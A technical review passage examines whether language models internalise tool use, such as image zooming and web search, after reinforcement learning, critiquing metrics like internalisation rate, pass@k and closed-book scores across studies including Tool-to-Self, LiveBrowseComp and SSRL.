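### Counting the questions a model absorbed

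Cui and colleagues took a model that had already learned to use image tools by imitation and trained it further, either with the tools or without them. Both versions used the same data and settings, and each was run four times. The version with tools learned faster and reached a peak score of 0.76, against 0.72 for the version without. The score of the version with tools then declined, while the other's kept improving.

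To measure how much the tool-trained model had absorbed, Cui and colleagues used "repairable" questions, which the original model answers wrongly by itself but correctly when given the tool's output. The internalisation rate is the share of these questions that the tool-trained model solves without tools but the twin trained without the tool does not.

The team sorted these questions into computation-bound and information-bound by shrinking each picture as the model's own software does, enlarging it again and running the tool on the result. If the tool's output still corrected the answer, the necessary detail had survived the shrinking and the question was computation-bound; if not, it was information-bound. The boundary between the two was roughly where the crucial detail was the size of one patch, the small square of picture that the model processes as a unit.

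The internalisation rate on computation-bound questions peaked at about 0.19 near step 163 and later fell to 0.14. On information-bound questions, it stayed at about 0.02.

The internalisation rate leaves out questions that only the twin solves. Let b be the number of repairable questions that only the tool-trained model solves, c the number that only the twin solves and n the total. The rate is b/n, but the difference in accuracy between the two models is (b − c)/n. A rate of 0.14 would mean no net gain if the twin alone solved another 14% of the questions. Cui and colleagues don't report c.

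The rate also includes run-to-run noise. If two models each have the same chance p of answering a question correctly, independently, the chance that the first is right and the second wrong is p × (1 − p). With p at 0.25, this is about 0.19, even though neither model is better. Real models trained on the same data tend to succeed on the same questions, so noise probably accounts for less than this, but it could account for a good part of the 0.19.

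Cui and colleagues treat the 0.02 on information-bound questions as the noise floor, but that value is too low to apply to the other questions. Both models almost always fail when the necessary detail is missing, so they rarely disagree by chance. With p at 0.02, the formula gives about 0.02. Comparing the twin's four runs with one another would give a better baseline, since any "internalisation" between two models that never had tools must be noise.

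The fall from 0.19 to 0.14 is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The model trained with the tool may have forgotten some of what it learned, or the model trained without it, which was still improving, may have learned to answer the same questions.

The result for information-bound questions is more reliable. The rate, b/n, was only 0.02, and the net gain, (b − c)/n, can't be larger than that. When the team raised the resolution so that the missing detail reached the model, the rate on these questions came close to the rate on computation-bound ones. They conclude that the obstacle was how the model receives the picture rather than how difficult the questions are. That is plausible, but a sharper picture also gives both models a better chance of answering correctly, which leaves more room for them to disagree by chance.

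### An image agent banned from using its tool

A tool might also help a model learn even if the model later stops using it. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) trained an image agent called Mini-o3 on roughly 1,200 questions about the positions of objects in 3D space, such as which of two things a person is facing. The agent could zoom in on parts of a picture, and did so in about 20% of its attempts early in training but about 2% by the end. Meanwhile, its accuracy on 3DSRBench, a test of 5,250 questions, rose to 59.2%.

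Outcome rewards thus made one model call Python more often and another almost stop zooming. The rule Hu and colleagues derived allows for both, depending on whether calling the tool helps.

Kim and colleagues then trained a matching model but prevented it from writing the tags that call the zoom tool, both in training and in the test. It scored 58.1%, 1.1 points lower than the model trained with the tool. They conclude that early experience with the tool helped the agent learn and remained useful after the agent had stopped zooming.

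A difference of 1.1 points is weak support for this. The team reports no repeated training runs, so the difference could be due to chance. The first agent could also still zoom during the test. If it zoomed in 2% of attempts, as it did late in training, those uses could account for up to 2 points.

A second pair of models gives stronger evidence. The team trained both with an extra term in the objective that encourages varied attempts by keeping the model's word choices from becoming too predictable. The agent with the zoom tool reached 62.9%, though by the end of training it used the tool in only about 3% of attempts. The version banned from using the tool reached 57.8%. Zooming in 3% of attempts could account for at most 3 of the 5.1 points of difference, provided the agent zoomed no more often in the test. Applying the extra term for only the first 60 steps still produced 62.5%, so most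 of the benefit came early. This comparison, too, rests on a single pair of runs.

Both versions also started from Mini-o3, which had already learned to zoom during extensive earlier training. The ban therefore tested what the tool added during a short final stage, not what the agent had gained from all its tool training. Rewarding the agent for zooming didn't help much either. It came to use the tool in every attempt and scored 59.9%.

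### Training meant to leave the skill behind

An outcome reward does not specifically train a model to do its tool's work, so some methods add training signals intended to teach this. In Tool-to-Self, Cui and colleagues use three image tools: one reads text, one converts charts into tables, and one locates objects and crops the picture around them.

Before reinforcement learning, Tool-to-Self trains the model to imitate examples in which a tool's output corrected one of the model's mistakes. It also adds a separate loss that trains the model to predict tool outputs, which Search-R1 excludes from its loss. Tool-to-Self selects or adjusts the examples so that every output depends only on details the model can see.

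During reinforcement learning, the tools gradually stop responding. Each call starts with a 100% chance of a real answer, and this falls steadily to zero over the first 500 of 600 steps. When the software withholds an answer, the model has to write what it thinks the tool would have returned and continue from there. The real tool still runs out of the model's sight, and the model earns an extra reward according to how closely its version matches the real output. The total reward is

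R = A + 0.5 × M,

where A is the reward for the final answer and M is the average match between the invented and real outputs.

Imitating the tool's output well helps little if the model can't reason from the imitation, so the method also includes self-distillation. A copy of the current model receives the real tool output, and the model is trained to give similar next-token probabilities to the copy's without seeing that output. This training applies only when the copy reaches the right answer.

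The finished model averaged 74.3 across eleven benchmarks without running any tools. A comparison model that started from the same imitation-trained model, but had ordinary reinforcement learning without tools, averaged 70.8. The finished model's internalisation rate on computation-bound questions was 0.42, which is too high to come from chance disagreement between two equally accurate, independent models. If each model has accuracy p, chance disagreement gives a rate of p × (1 − p), which is at most 0.25.

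On at least one benchmark, the gap between Tool-to-Self and its twin overstates Tool-to-Self's improvement. The original model scored 78.5 on V\*, the test of fine visual detail, before any of this training. Tool-to-Self then scored 85.2 and the twin 73.3, so 5.2 of the 11.9 points between them come from the twin's decline.

Cui and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which of them mattered.

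| Version of the training | Internalisation rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.42 | 74.3 |
| No self-distillation | 0.35 | 73.6 |
| No reward for matching the tool | 0.30 | 73.0 |
| All tools withdrawn at once at step 250 | 0.27 | 72.5 |
| No practice at predicting outputs before reinforcement learning | 0.18 | 71.5 |
| Neither self-distillation nor the matching reward | 0.16 | 72.1 |
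| A charge for each tool call instead of gradual withdrawal | 0.13 | 71.9 |

Withdrawing the tool gradually is evidently not enough. Without the self-distillation and the matching reward, the rate was 0.16, close to the 0.14 after ordinary tool training. The comparison with the twin is therefore a fair test of the method as a whole, which includes a great deal of direct teaching from the tools' outputs, but it doesn't show that calling tools by itself produced the gain.

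The model still writes tool requests after the tools are completely withdrawn during training. Such requests often ruined the attempt in the Countdown experiment, but they do little harm here because the model has learned to supply an answer and carry on. Disabling the tools and removing the instructions about them lowered average accuracy by less than 1.6% in relative terms.

*SpatialCLI* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also trains a model to work without its tools. The tools are specialist vision models that locate objects, trace their outlines, estimate distances and work out which way things are facing. The main model first learns to use them through imitation and reinforcement learning. The researchers then rewrite the model's successful attempts as explanations of what the tools found and how those findings lead to the answer, much as R1-Searcher++ rewrites successful searches. In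 the last stage, the model learns to produce these explanations without tools, while continuing to practise on the original attempts, which used tools.

The team tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 516 multiple-choice questions that require several of these skills at once. Without tools, it scored 35.3% before training and 72.7% after. With tools, the trained model scored 91.3%.

Ordinary tool training had done little for the model's ability without tools. At the start of the last stage, the model had learned to use the tools well but scored only 40.1% without them. A version trained only on tool-using attempts in the last stage reached 42.2% without tools, while reinforcement learning with no tools at all produced 52.7%. As in the Countdown experiment, the model that practised without tools did better without them, but here the training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the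 effect of practising without tools.

The 20-point gap between 52.7% and 72.7% reflects the effect of the whole training programme, including written explanations that the model trained without the tool never saw. A narrower comparison suggests that the tool results were an important part of that effect. Training on explanations built from tool results brought the score without tools to 71.1%, compared with 45.0% after training on reasoning without that evidence.

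Zhou and colleagues also measured how closely the model could reproduce the tools' outputs without calling them. Their index rose from 45.6 to 61.6 during the last stage, roughly in step with the model's tool-free score. This is better evidence of internalisation than the score alone, since a model could have improved its answers without getting better at judging distances or finding outlines.

A simpler approach is to penalise unnecessary tool calls during training. *AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) did this with Qwen2.5 models trained to solve maths problems with Python. The penalty applies only to correct attempts, and only on problems that the model solves more than 20% of the time. It is capped so that getting the right answer always matters more than avoiding a call. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter model's average number of calls per problem fell from 0.83 to 0.02, while its accuracy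 rose from 91.0% to 92.8%.

Fang and Sun then set the number of permitted calls to zero, so the software rejected every request. On the 2024 AIME, the penalised model beat the ordinary tool-trained model by 4.8 points, which they take as a sign that it had internalised the reasoning. The test has only 30 problems, so 4.8 points is about one and a half problems, although they averaged over 16 attempts at each.

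Both models had trained with Python, so the comparison tests the effect of the penalty rather than the tool. Even that effect is uncertain, because the penalised model may have reasoned better or may just have made fewer calls and so lost fewer points to refusals.

Fang and Sun also tried the method on question answering with Search-R1. In preliminary results, they report that the model internalised the retrieval of common knowledge and searched only when necessary. But a penalty on easy questions would reduce searching even if the model learned no new facts, because it could stop looking up what it already knew. To show that practice with the search engine helped, they would need to compare the model's closed-book accuracy with that of an otherwise identical model trained on the same questions without search.

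## Search agents tested without a search engine

Lin and colleagues came close to making that comparison. They took two models with 3 billion weights each, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, and trained three copies of each on the same 8,192 questions. The first copy made ten attempts at each question from its own knowledge. The second made five attempts with a search engine, following the Search-R1 recipe. The third made both sets of attempts.

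The third copy only matched the first copy's average accuracy on a closed-book test, so searching probably taught it little that it could use without a search engine, though it may have raised its accuracy by a point or two.

Practice without search raised scores. Across seven question-answering datasets, the first copy of Qwen2.5 averaged 23.1%, compared with 19.1% for the original model reasoning step by step. For Llama 3.2, the averages were 29.6% and 22.0%. So when a search-trained model's closed-book score rises by this much, the whole rise may come from practice at answering questions.

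The third copy kept practising without search, so it can't show what happens to a model that trains only with search. The published Search-R1 model, which did train that way, had a closed-book accuracy of 27.6%. The 7-billion-weight model that Lin and colleagues trained without search had the same accuracy, which would put internalisation at zero. But the identical figures are in doubt, and the two models may not have trained on the same questions.

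### A before-and-after test on the live web

In a larger experiment, *ModalSearcher* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B to research questions about text and images on the live web. The model could search for pages and pictures, find pages related to a picture, and open what it found. It first learned to imitate about 16,000 examples, with searches written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and then trained on 5,800 more with reinforcement learning. Its average accuracy on four benchmarks, in per cent, was as follows:

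| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-free accuracy | 14.0 | 14.4 |
| Tool-available accuracy | 27.7 | 49.4 |
| Tool gap (points) | 13.7 | 35.0 |

Accuracy with the tools rose by 21.7 points, of which 0.4 were tool-free drift and 21.3 were tool-induced drift. In the zoom experiment, 15.0 of Qwen2.5-VL's 23.4 points were tool-free drift. The difference makes sense if most web questions require information the model doesn't have.

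The choice of training questions also made the model less likely to improve at answering without tools. While writing their text questions, Yin and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, try to answer each draft without the source article, and they discarded the drafts it answered correctly. The smaller model would then rarely earn a reward by remembering an answer. A copy of the smaller model trained on the same questions without tools might not have improved much either, because nearly all its attempts would have failed.

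If the trained agent wasted some attempts calling tools it no longer had, as the Countdown model did, the 14.4% could also hide a small gain in knowledge. But the agent clearly came to depend more on its tools. On VisBrowse, a test that requires finding new images, removing both kinds of image search lowered the trained agent's score by 12.1 points and the original model's by only 2.4.

### When the model decides whether to search

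After training with search, MMSearch-R1's model answered more questions correctly without searching. The search tool was still available, however, and training changed which questions the model chose to answer without it. The increase therefore isn't evidence that the model would do better with the tool removed.

Suppose a model can answer the same 40 questions out of 100 from memory before and after training. Before training, it searches on 90 questions and answers the other 10 without searching, getting 8 right. After training, it searches on 55 and answers 45 without searching, getting 34 right. The number of answers that are "correct without search" rises from 8 to 34 only because the model searches less often.

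The count of correct answers a model gives without searching can be misleading. In tests by Lin and colleagues, the published Search-R1 model searched on every question, so its count was zero, even though its closed-book accuracy was 27.6%.

A model may also skip searches that it needs. Lin and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5 with a small penalty for each search in a correct attempt. On average, it skipped searching on 77% of the questions it could answer alone, but when it skipped searching, it answered only 36% of questions correctly.

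A fall in the number of searches is equally weak evidence that a model has absorbed knowledge. In *REDSearcher*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter research agent. During reinforcement learning, its average number of tool calls per question fell from 100.6 to 90.1, while its average score on four benchmarks rose from 47.4 to 51.3. They attribute this to more efficient searching, which is plausible, since an agent that writes better queries needs fewer of them. The agent in *ModalSearcher* also made fewer searches on two of its four benchmarks, yet its average accuracy without tools barely changed.

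Chu and colleagues tested their agent without tools, and it scored lowest of the systems they compared, although it was among the strongest of its size with tools. They interpret the low score without tools as a sign that the agent relied less on memorised facts or on overlap between its training data and the benchmarks. Like Yin and colleagues, they excluded training questions that a model had answered without tools.

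But the compared systems started from different models, some of them much larger, and a larger model usually contains more knowledge before search training. Showing the effect of the training would require the tool-free score of the model that REDSearcher started from.

Chu and colleagues also recommend the gain from tools as a better measure of search ability than the final score. The gain excludes answers the model already knew, but it also favours models that know little. Suppose one agent scores 5% without tools and 50% with them, and another scores 30% and 60%. The first gains more, 45 points against 30, partly because it missed more questions without tools and so had more room to improve. As a share of the questions each agent missed without tools, the net gains are 47% (45/95) and 43% (30/70), so the two may be nearly equal at finding what they don't know.

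### How many research questions need no research

Models can answer many questions without searching, even in benchmarks designed for web research. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), whose team includes some of the REDSearcher researchers, reports closed-book tests of six recent models on four benchmarks. BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in 2025, has 1,266 questions that describe something obscure through a string of clues and usually take a lot of browsing to answer. BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese counterpart. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has difficult academic questions from specialists, and GAIA tests general assistants that use tools.

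Each model answered every question four times without tools. Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, pass@4 ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had the highest score, on BrowseComp-ZH. MiniMax M2.5 reached 44.5% on BrowseComp.

Pass@4 is a generous measure because it counts a question as solved if at least one of four attempts is right. If MiniMax M2.5 got each of those BrowseComp questions right only once, its average accuracy per attempt would be 11.1%. The closed-book prompt also included an instruction to make a best guess when uncertain, so some of the successes may be lucky guesses.

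The paper gives most of its later scores as avg@4, the average accuracy over the four attempts. Comparing avg@4 with pass@4 would distort the gap between scores with and without search. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 with search had a pass@4 of 73.0%, which is 28.5 points above its closed-book pass@4. Its avg@4 with search was 60.4%, only 15.9 points above the same closed-book pass@4.

In the closed-book test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered with its extended reasoning switched off, while several other models reasoned at length first. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the lowest closed-book score on BrowseComp, 20.4%, and the largest reported gain from search, 49.4 points. If it reasoned normally in the search runs, part of that gain came from the reasoning.

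On HLE, search added only 5.8 points for MiniMax M2.5, 8.0 for ByteDance's Seed 2.0 and 9.0 for Kimi K2.6. The paper attributes closed-book success to "intrinsic knowledge", but many academic questions test reasoning as much as facts, so a model may have worked out the answer to a mathematics problem rather than recalled it.

### What a closed-book success can mean

When a model answers a question correctly both with a search engine and without one (closed-book), the search may only have confirmed the answer the model would have given anyway.

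The model may have learned the facts behind a question from general reading without ever seeing the question itself. It could also have memorised the test, since BrowseComp was public before most of these models came out. One way to check would be to write new questions about the same facts. A model should do about as well on these if it knows the facts, and worse if it has memorised the test.

A correct answer also doesn't show that a model searched internally, because recall can produce the same answer and the same score. Chu and colleagues give the example of a research question asking which 1990 gangster film has the director's own daughter playing the main character's daughter. A model might think of *The Godfather Part III* at once, which is recall. It might instead search internally by listing *Goodfellas*, *Miller's Crossing* and *The Godfather Part III*, considering who directed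 each and who played the daughter, and picking the one that fits.

The closed-book prompt in *LiveBrowseComp* encouraged internal search by instructing the models to break down each clue, check it against what they knew and commit to the candidate that fitted best. Some of the 44.5% may therefore come from internal search. The only way to tell how much is to read the models' reasoning, which is not always a reliable record of how they reached their answers.

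For each query the models wrote while they had a search tool, the team traced whether the key information first appeared in the search results or in the model's own reasoning. More than half of every model's queries came from its own reasoning, and the share rose above 60% late in the task. The team concludes that the agents mostly think of an answer first and use the web to confirm it.

This partly resembles internal search, since the model generates the candidates itself. But it then checks them with an external tool, so the behaviour doesn't show that it could complete the search without one. A query from the model's own reasoning also need not come from memory, because the model may have combined two clues in the question.

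The six models also have no otherwise identical versions trained without search, and their developers trained them on different data, so the tests don't isolate the effect of training with search. A high closed-book score could come from ordinary pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text before it has any tools.

### Searching when the evidence is missing

The team next left the search tool working but removed every document that supported the right answer. It used BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed library of documents labeled by their relevance to each question. The agents could then find only irrelevant documents and ones that looked promising but didn't help.

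All six models scored lower in this test than they did closed-book. Their average pass@4, the metric used in both conditions, fell from 26.1% to 6.2%. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%, and Kimi K2.6 fell 23.2 percentage points to 2.3%.

The team argues that a good agent should keep a plausible answer when its searches find nothing useful, and that these agents instead abandon it after seeing poor results. Some of that probably happened, but the two conditions also used different prompts. The closed-book prompt asked for a best guess, while the default search prompt asked for evidence from several sources and told the model to avoid unsupported speculation. A model that followed those instructions might have withheld an answer it would have given closed-book.

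Repeating the altered-library test with the closed-book prompt's advice to guess would help separate the two explanations. If MiniMax M2.5 then scored close to 44.5%, its tendency not to guess without that advice would account for most of the drop. If it still scored near 8.0%, the misleading documents would be the more likely cause.

Either way, 8.0% would be a misleading baseline, like the scores with the calculator that returned nothing. It is not the model's accuracy without tools, and treating it as such would greatly overstate how much the model needs to search.

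The agents also didn't always use good evidence when they had it. In runs with the full library, the team checked whether a supporting document influenced the agent's reasoning or answer within three rounds of being found. It did in 24.7% to 32.2% of cases for the four models reported. Some of the unused documents may have repeated what the agent already knew, so not using them wasn't necessarily a failure.

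### Questions newer than the model

A model can't recall a fact that first appeared after its training ended, so questions about such facts control for parametric knowledge. If a model answers them with a search engine but not without one, it must have retrieved something it needed.

To build such a test, the *LiveBrowseComp* team collected events from the previous 90 days, using databases of news, films, video games, sports results, earthquakes and software security flaws. It chose obscure events because developers sometimes update models with major news within days. It discarded facts that might soon change, such as a film's box-office total.

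Human writers turned these events into 335 questions, each with at least one clue from the 90-day window. Other people checked the answers and looked for older sources. They removed a question if older sources could replace all the recent ones, or if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes.

The answer need not be recent. For one question, the answer is 2020, the year of a flaw in an email marketing tool. That flaw is identified using the severity score of another software flaw, disclosed in 2026. A model could guess 2020 without knowing about the 2026 flaw, so a closed-book score slightly above zero wouldn't necessarily mean that the facts had leaked into training.

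All eleven models in this part of the study scored below 2% closed-book, which is fewer than seven of the 335 questions. With search, their avg@4 ranged from 28.0% for MiniMax M2.5 to 43.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The closed-book scores appear to be pass@4, which is never lower than avg@4, so closed-book avg@4 must also be below 2%. Each model's tool gap in avg@4 was therefore at least 26 points, and almost all of the correct answers depended on what the models found by searching.

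The fresh questions can also test whether recall inflated the agents' scores on BrowseComp. Every agent scored lower on the fresh questions, with drops ranging from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0. The abstract gives the range as 25 to 40 points, which doesn't match the paper's own scores. The table shows the six models from the altered-library test. Its first column is closed-book pass@4 on BrowseComp-Plus, and the next two are avg@4 with search.

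| Model | Closed-book | BrowseComp with search | LiveBrowseComp with search | Drop with search (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5 | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 |

Harder questions would also lower the scores, so the team asked people to solve questions from both benchmarks using web search, spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the fresh ones, in similar amounts of time. This is good evidence that the fresh questions are not much harder for people. They could still be harder for agents, for example if the one search service that all the agents used covers recent, obscure pages poorly.

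Recall probably helped the agents on BrowseComp, but something else, perhaps how well each one handles recent web pages, must account for much of the variation in how far their scores fell. The table gives little support for the idea that models with higher closed-book scores lost more points. MiniMax M2.5's closed-book score was nearly twice GLM 5.1's, but its score with search fell slightly less. DeepSeek V4 Pro's closed-book score was between those of the two GLM models, yet it lost far fewer points than either.

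The paper also argues that BrowseComp rankings no longer predict performance reliably. The rank correlation between BrowseComp and the fresh questions was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. But 0.74 is still fairly strong, and with only eleven models, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

The seven datasets used to test Search-R1, by contrast, appeared between 2017 and 2023, and the search engine used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Qwen2.5 was released in 2024, so it could have read about nearly every answer during pretraining. A closed-book score of 27.6% on those questions may come entirely from recall. *LiveBrowseComp* will eventually have the same problem, because later models can learn the facts behind its 335 questions. Each new model therefore has to be tested on facts newer than its training data.

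A near-zero score on fresh questions is also weak evidence of whether a model can search internally. A model will rarely find the right answer if it doesn't know the fact that sets that answer apart, however carefully it compares the candidates it can think of. To test whether training with a search engine improves closed-book answers, an experimenter would need older questions, whose facts the model might know, and an otherwise identical model trained without search. The experimenter could then use fresh questions to estimate how often each model guesses correctly.

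## Models that write their own search results

A language model can write a search query and then write the results itself. *SSRL* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-search. The paper measures how many questions models can answer this way, then uses reinforcement learning to improve their scores.

The prompt is nearly the same as Search-R1's, except that the model has to supply the search results itself. Suppose the question is which country the architect of the Sydney Opera House came from. The model writes that it needs the architect's name, followed by the query "Sydney Opera House architect". It then writes its own passage, such as "Jørn Utzon designed the Sydney Opera House", where Search-R1 would insert real ones. Next it writes a second query, "Jørn Utzon nationality", a second passage describing Utzon as Danish, and the answer, Denmark. The model writes all of this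 as a single text, with tags separating the queries, passages and answer.

The passages look like retrieved documents but are no more reliable than the model's memory. Fan and colleagues show a model's two attempts to say whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. In one, the model wrote that Derrickson grew up in Ontario and answered no. In the other, it wrote that he was born in the United States and correctly answered yes.

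### What a thousand attempts can show

Fan and colleagues first sampled up to 1,024 answers per question from models they had not trained further, and reported pass@k. If a model gives n answers to a question and c of them are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k),

where "a choose b" is the number of ways to pick b items from a. The reported score is the average over all questions.

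For example, suppose 3 of 10 answers are correct. Pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. Of the 252 ways to pick five of the ten answers, 21 contain only wrong answers, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. An estimate from ten samples is rough. If the model's true success rate were exactly 0.3, five new attempts would include a correct answer with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83.

On Bamboogle, a small set of two-step questions, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 87.2% of questions correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts (pass@1024), about two and a half times its pass@1. Averaged over six question-answering datasets, its score rose from 25.5% with one attempt to 67.8% with 1,024. Scores on BrowseComp also rose steadily with more attempts. With enough attempts, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B passed the 10% that Fan and colleagues give for OpenAI's o1, but o1's figure is for a single answer to each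 question.

Pass@1024 is the highest score a model could get if something picked out the correct answers from its 1,024 attempts at each question. Someone who doesn't know the answer can't make use of a correct attempt, because they can't tell which one it is. Chance also raises the score. A model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of guessing an answer will get it at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. On a yes-or-no question like the one about the two directors, ten random guesses would include the right answer 99.9% of the time.

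*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that pass@k, the share of questions solved within k attempts, approaches 100% as k grows if the model has a nonzero chance of solving each question. Fan and colleagues modelled this share as exp(a × kᵇ), with a = −1.263 and b = −0.183 for Llama-3.1-8B. Their curve predicts 70.2% at 1,024 attempts, close to the measured 67.8%. Because b is negative, the curve also approaches 100% as k grows, so it can't show the limit of the model's knowledge.

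Random guessing rarely produces the right name for an obscure person, so much of the 87.2% probably reflects some knowledge. The model may have narrowed the possibilities to a few dozen names without knowing which was correct. Allowing many attempts also hides differences between models. On TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 81.2% and 81.4% with 1,024 attempts. With one attempt, averaged over the six datasets, they were almost ten points apart.

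*Beyond Pass@k* proposes reporting the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least a given fraction of attempts. Suppose one model always gets the same 30 of 100 questions right and the rest wrong, while another has a 30% chance on every question. Both have a pass@1 of 0.30, but their pass@10 scores are 0.30 and 0.97. If a question counts only when the model answers it correctly in at least half of its attempts, the first model still scores 0.30 and the second scores zero. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of AI agents, similarly reports both pass@8 and the share of tasks that a model completes in all eight attempts.

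Majority voting is a way to pick an answer without knowing which is right. The model answers many times, and its most common answer becomes the final one. Fan and colleagues found that voting improved accuracy only marginally, even with many more samples. In the example with 3 correct answers out of 10, voting fails if four of the wrong answers are the same. Yang and colleagues also found only small gains from voting over 32 answers.

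### Training on self-written passages

Self-search reinforcement learning (SSRL) trains a model to do better on the first attempt. The training questions come from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and the model makes five attempts at each. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 in the right format and 0.9 in the wrong format. A wrong answer in the right format gets 0.1, and anything else gets 0. To pass the format check, the text must begin with reasoning, end with an answer, have no empty parts, and include a passage after every query.

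As in Search-R1, the loss excludes the passages, although here the model wrote them itself. Fan and colleagues found that excluding them still improved the results. They suggest that this stops the model from copying its passages and encourages more detailed reasoning.

After training, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 43.1% over the six datasets with one attempt at each question, about the same as the 42.9% it reached with eight attempts before training. SSRL may have worked mainly by making the model more likely to give answers it already produced occasionally. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in models trained without any search format, which did as well with one or two attempts after training as they had with 16 or 32 before it.

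Testing whether SSRL also made new answers reachable would require comparing pass@k at high k before and after training. A rise in pass@1 isn't enough, because *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that pass@1 can rise while pass@k at high k falls.

Fan and colleagues also trained models using passages written by a copy of the model frozen before training. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 22.4% this way, slightly below the 25.0% it scored without training, using ordinary step-by-step reasoning. This suggests that much of the gain from SSRL comes from writing more accurate passages, which is a form of recall. The mask doesn't prevent this, since the same weights produce the queries, passages and answers. But training with the frozen copy collapsed after about 100 steps, so the low score may partly reflect an unstable run.

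### Comparison with models that use a search engine

Fan and colleagues compared SSRL with Search-R1 and with *ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), which trains a model on simulated search results. A second language model writes these results. Its prompt contains the question and the correct answer, so it can supply facts that the model in training doesn't know.

The second model can also write deliberately unhelpful passages, and Sun and colleagues make these more common as training proceeds. Most of the increase comes late, so a share that rises from 0 to 50% is only about 17% halfway through training. At test time, the trained model uses Google.

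Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to search, using passages written by a 14-billion-parameter model in one version and passages from Google in another. The first version averaged 34.5% across seven datasets, and the second averaged 32.8%. So a model can learn to use a search engine without having one during training. This doesn't show that it can do without one afterwards, because the test included real searches.

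SSRL's models, by contrast, had no search engine in the main test. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of the better version of each method. I used the individual scores to calculate the averages that exclude Bamboogle.

| Training method | Llama-3.2-3B, six datasets | Llama-3.2-3B, without Bamboogle | Llama-3.1-8B, six datasets | Llama-3.1-8B, without Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
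| SSRL, no search engine | 35.2 | 34.6 | 43.1 | 40.9 |
| ZeroSearch, tested with Google | 34.0 | 37.8 | 41.5 | 41.8 |
| Search-R1, tested with Google | 32.6 | 35.2 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| Plain reasoning, no search engine | 26.5 | 27.6 | 38.6 | 36.9 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that SSRL beats training with external search, but its lead depends entirely on Bamboogle. That comparison looks unsound because the methods seem to have answered different sets of questions. The SSRL scores, 38.4% and 54.4%, are 48 and 68 out of 125, which is the size of the full set. The Search-R1 scores, 19.4% and 36.1%, don't correspond to any whole number out of 125, but they match 14 and 26 out of 72.

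The scores for the other trained 3-billion-weight Llama models also match those published by Sun and colleagues, who gave their models five passages per search. Fan and colleagues describe a limit of three. If Fan and colleagues reused the earlier scores, the methods weren't tested under the same conditions.

With Qwen2.5, SSRL lost clearly. The 7-billion-weight model averaged 30.2%, compared with 36.2% for Search-R1 and 37.7% for ZeroSearch.

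A Llama model without a search engine came close to models that had one. But the comparison used six of the seven older datasets on which Search-R1 was tested, so recall could account for much of the result.

### Replacing the passages with real search results

Fan and colleagues then gave the SSRL models real search results in place of their own passages. This required no further training because the format was the same as Search-R1's. They also tested the models on 200 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models often get wrong. Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

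| Model after SSRL | Six datasets, own passages | Six datasets, real results | SimpleQA, own passages | SimpleQA, real results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.2 | 41.8 | 4.5 | 45.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.1 | 40.2 | 7.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.0 | 33.0 | 2.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.2 | 46.8 | 4.0 | 51.0 |

On the six datasets, Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse with real search results than with those it wrote itself. Fan and colleagues suggest that it had trouble using passages unlike its own. On SimpleQA, real results raised its score fivefold, and the other models gained even more. The models mostly lacked the facts needed to answer SimpleQA's questions, and practice at writing passages had not taught them those facts.

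These tests add a tool after training instead of removing one, as a tool ablation does. The SSRL models had never trained with a search engine, so their scores without one can't be evidence of internalisation. At most, those scores show how well a model can answer from memory when it writes in the format of a search.

### Search-shaped text and search

Fan and colleagues taught the model the search format by describing it in the prompt and rewarding the model for following it. But the format check printed in their paper doesn't require any queries, so a text with only reasoning and an answer would also pass. During training, the newer Qwen3 models wrote fewer and fewer queries until they wrote none. Qwen3-8B still averaged 29.6%, close to Qwen2.5-7B's 30.2%, though the Qwen3-8B score may come from a checkpoint saved before the model stopped writing queries.

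Even when the model writes queries and passages, it may be recalling facts rather than searching. In the Sydney Opera House example, it recalls one architect and then his nationality, without comparing him with another candidate.

One of the published examples is closer to search. Qwen3-32B, with extended thinking switched on, was asked for the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. It wrote a passage naming two possible directors, then a query about each one's mother. It came up with only one mother's name and gave that as its answer, which was wrong. It had chosen between the two men by whose mother it could name, rather than by who had directed the film.

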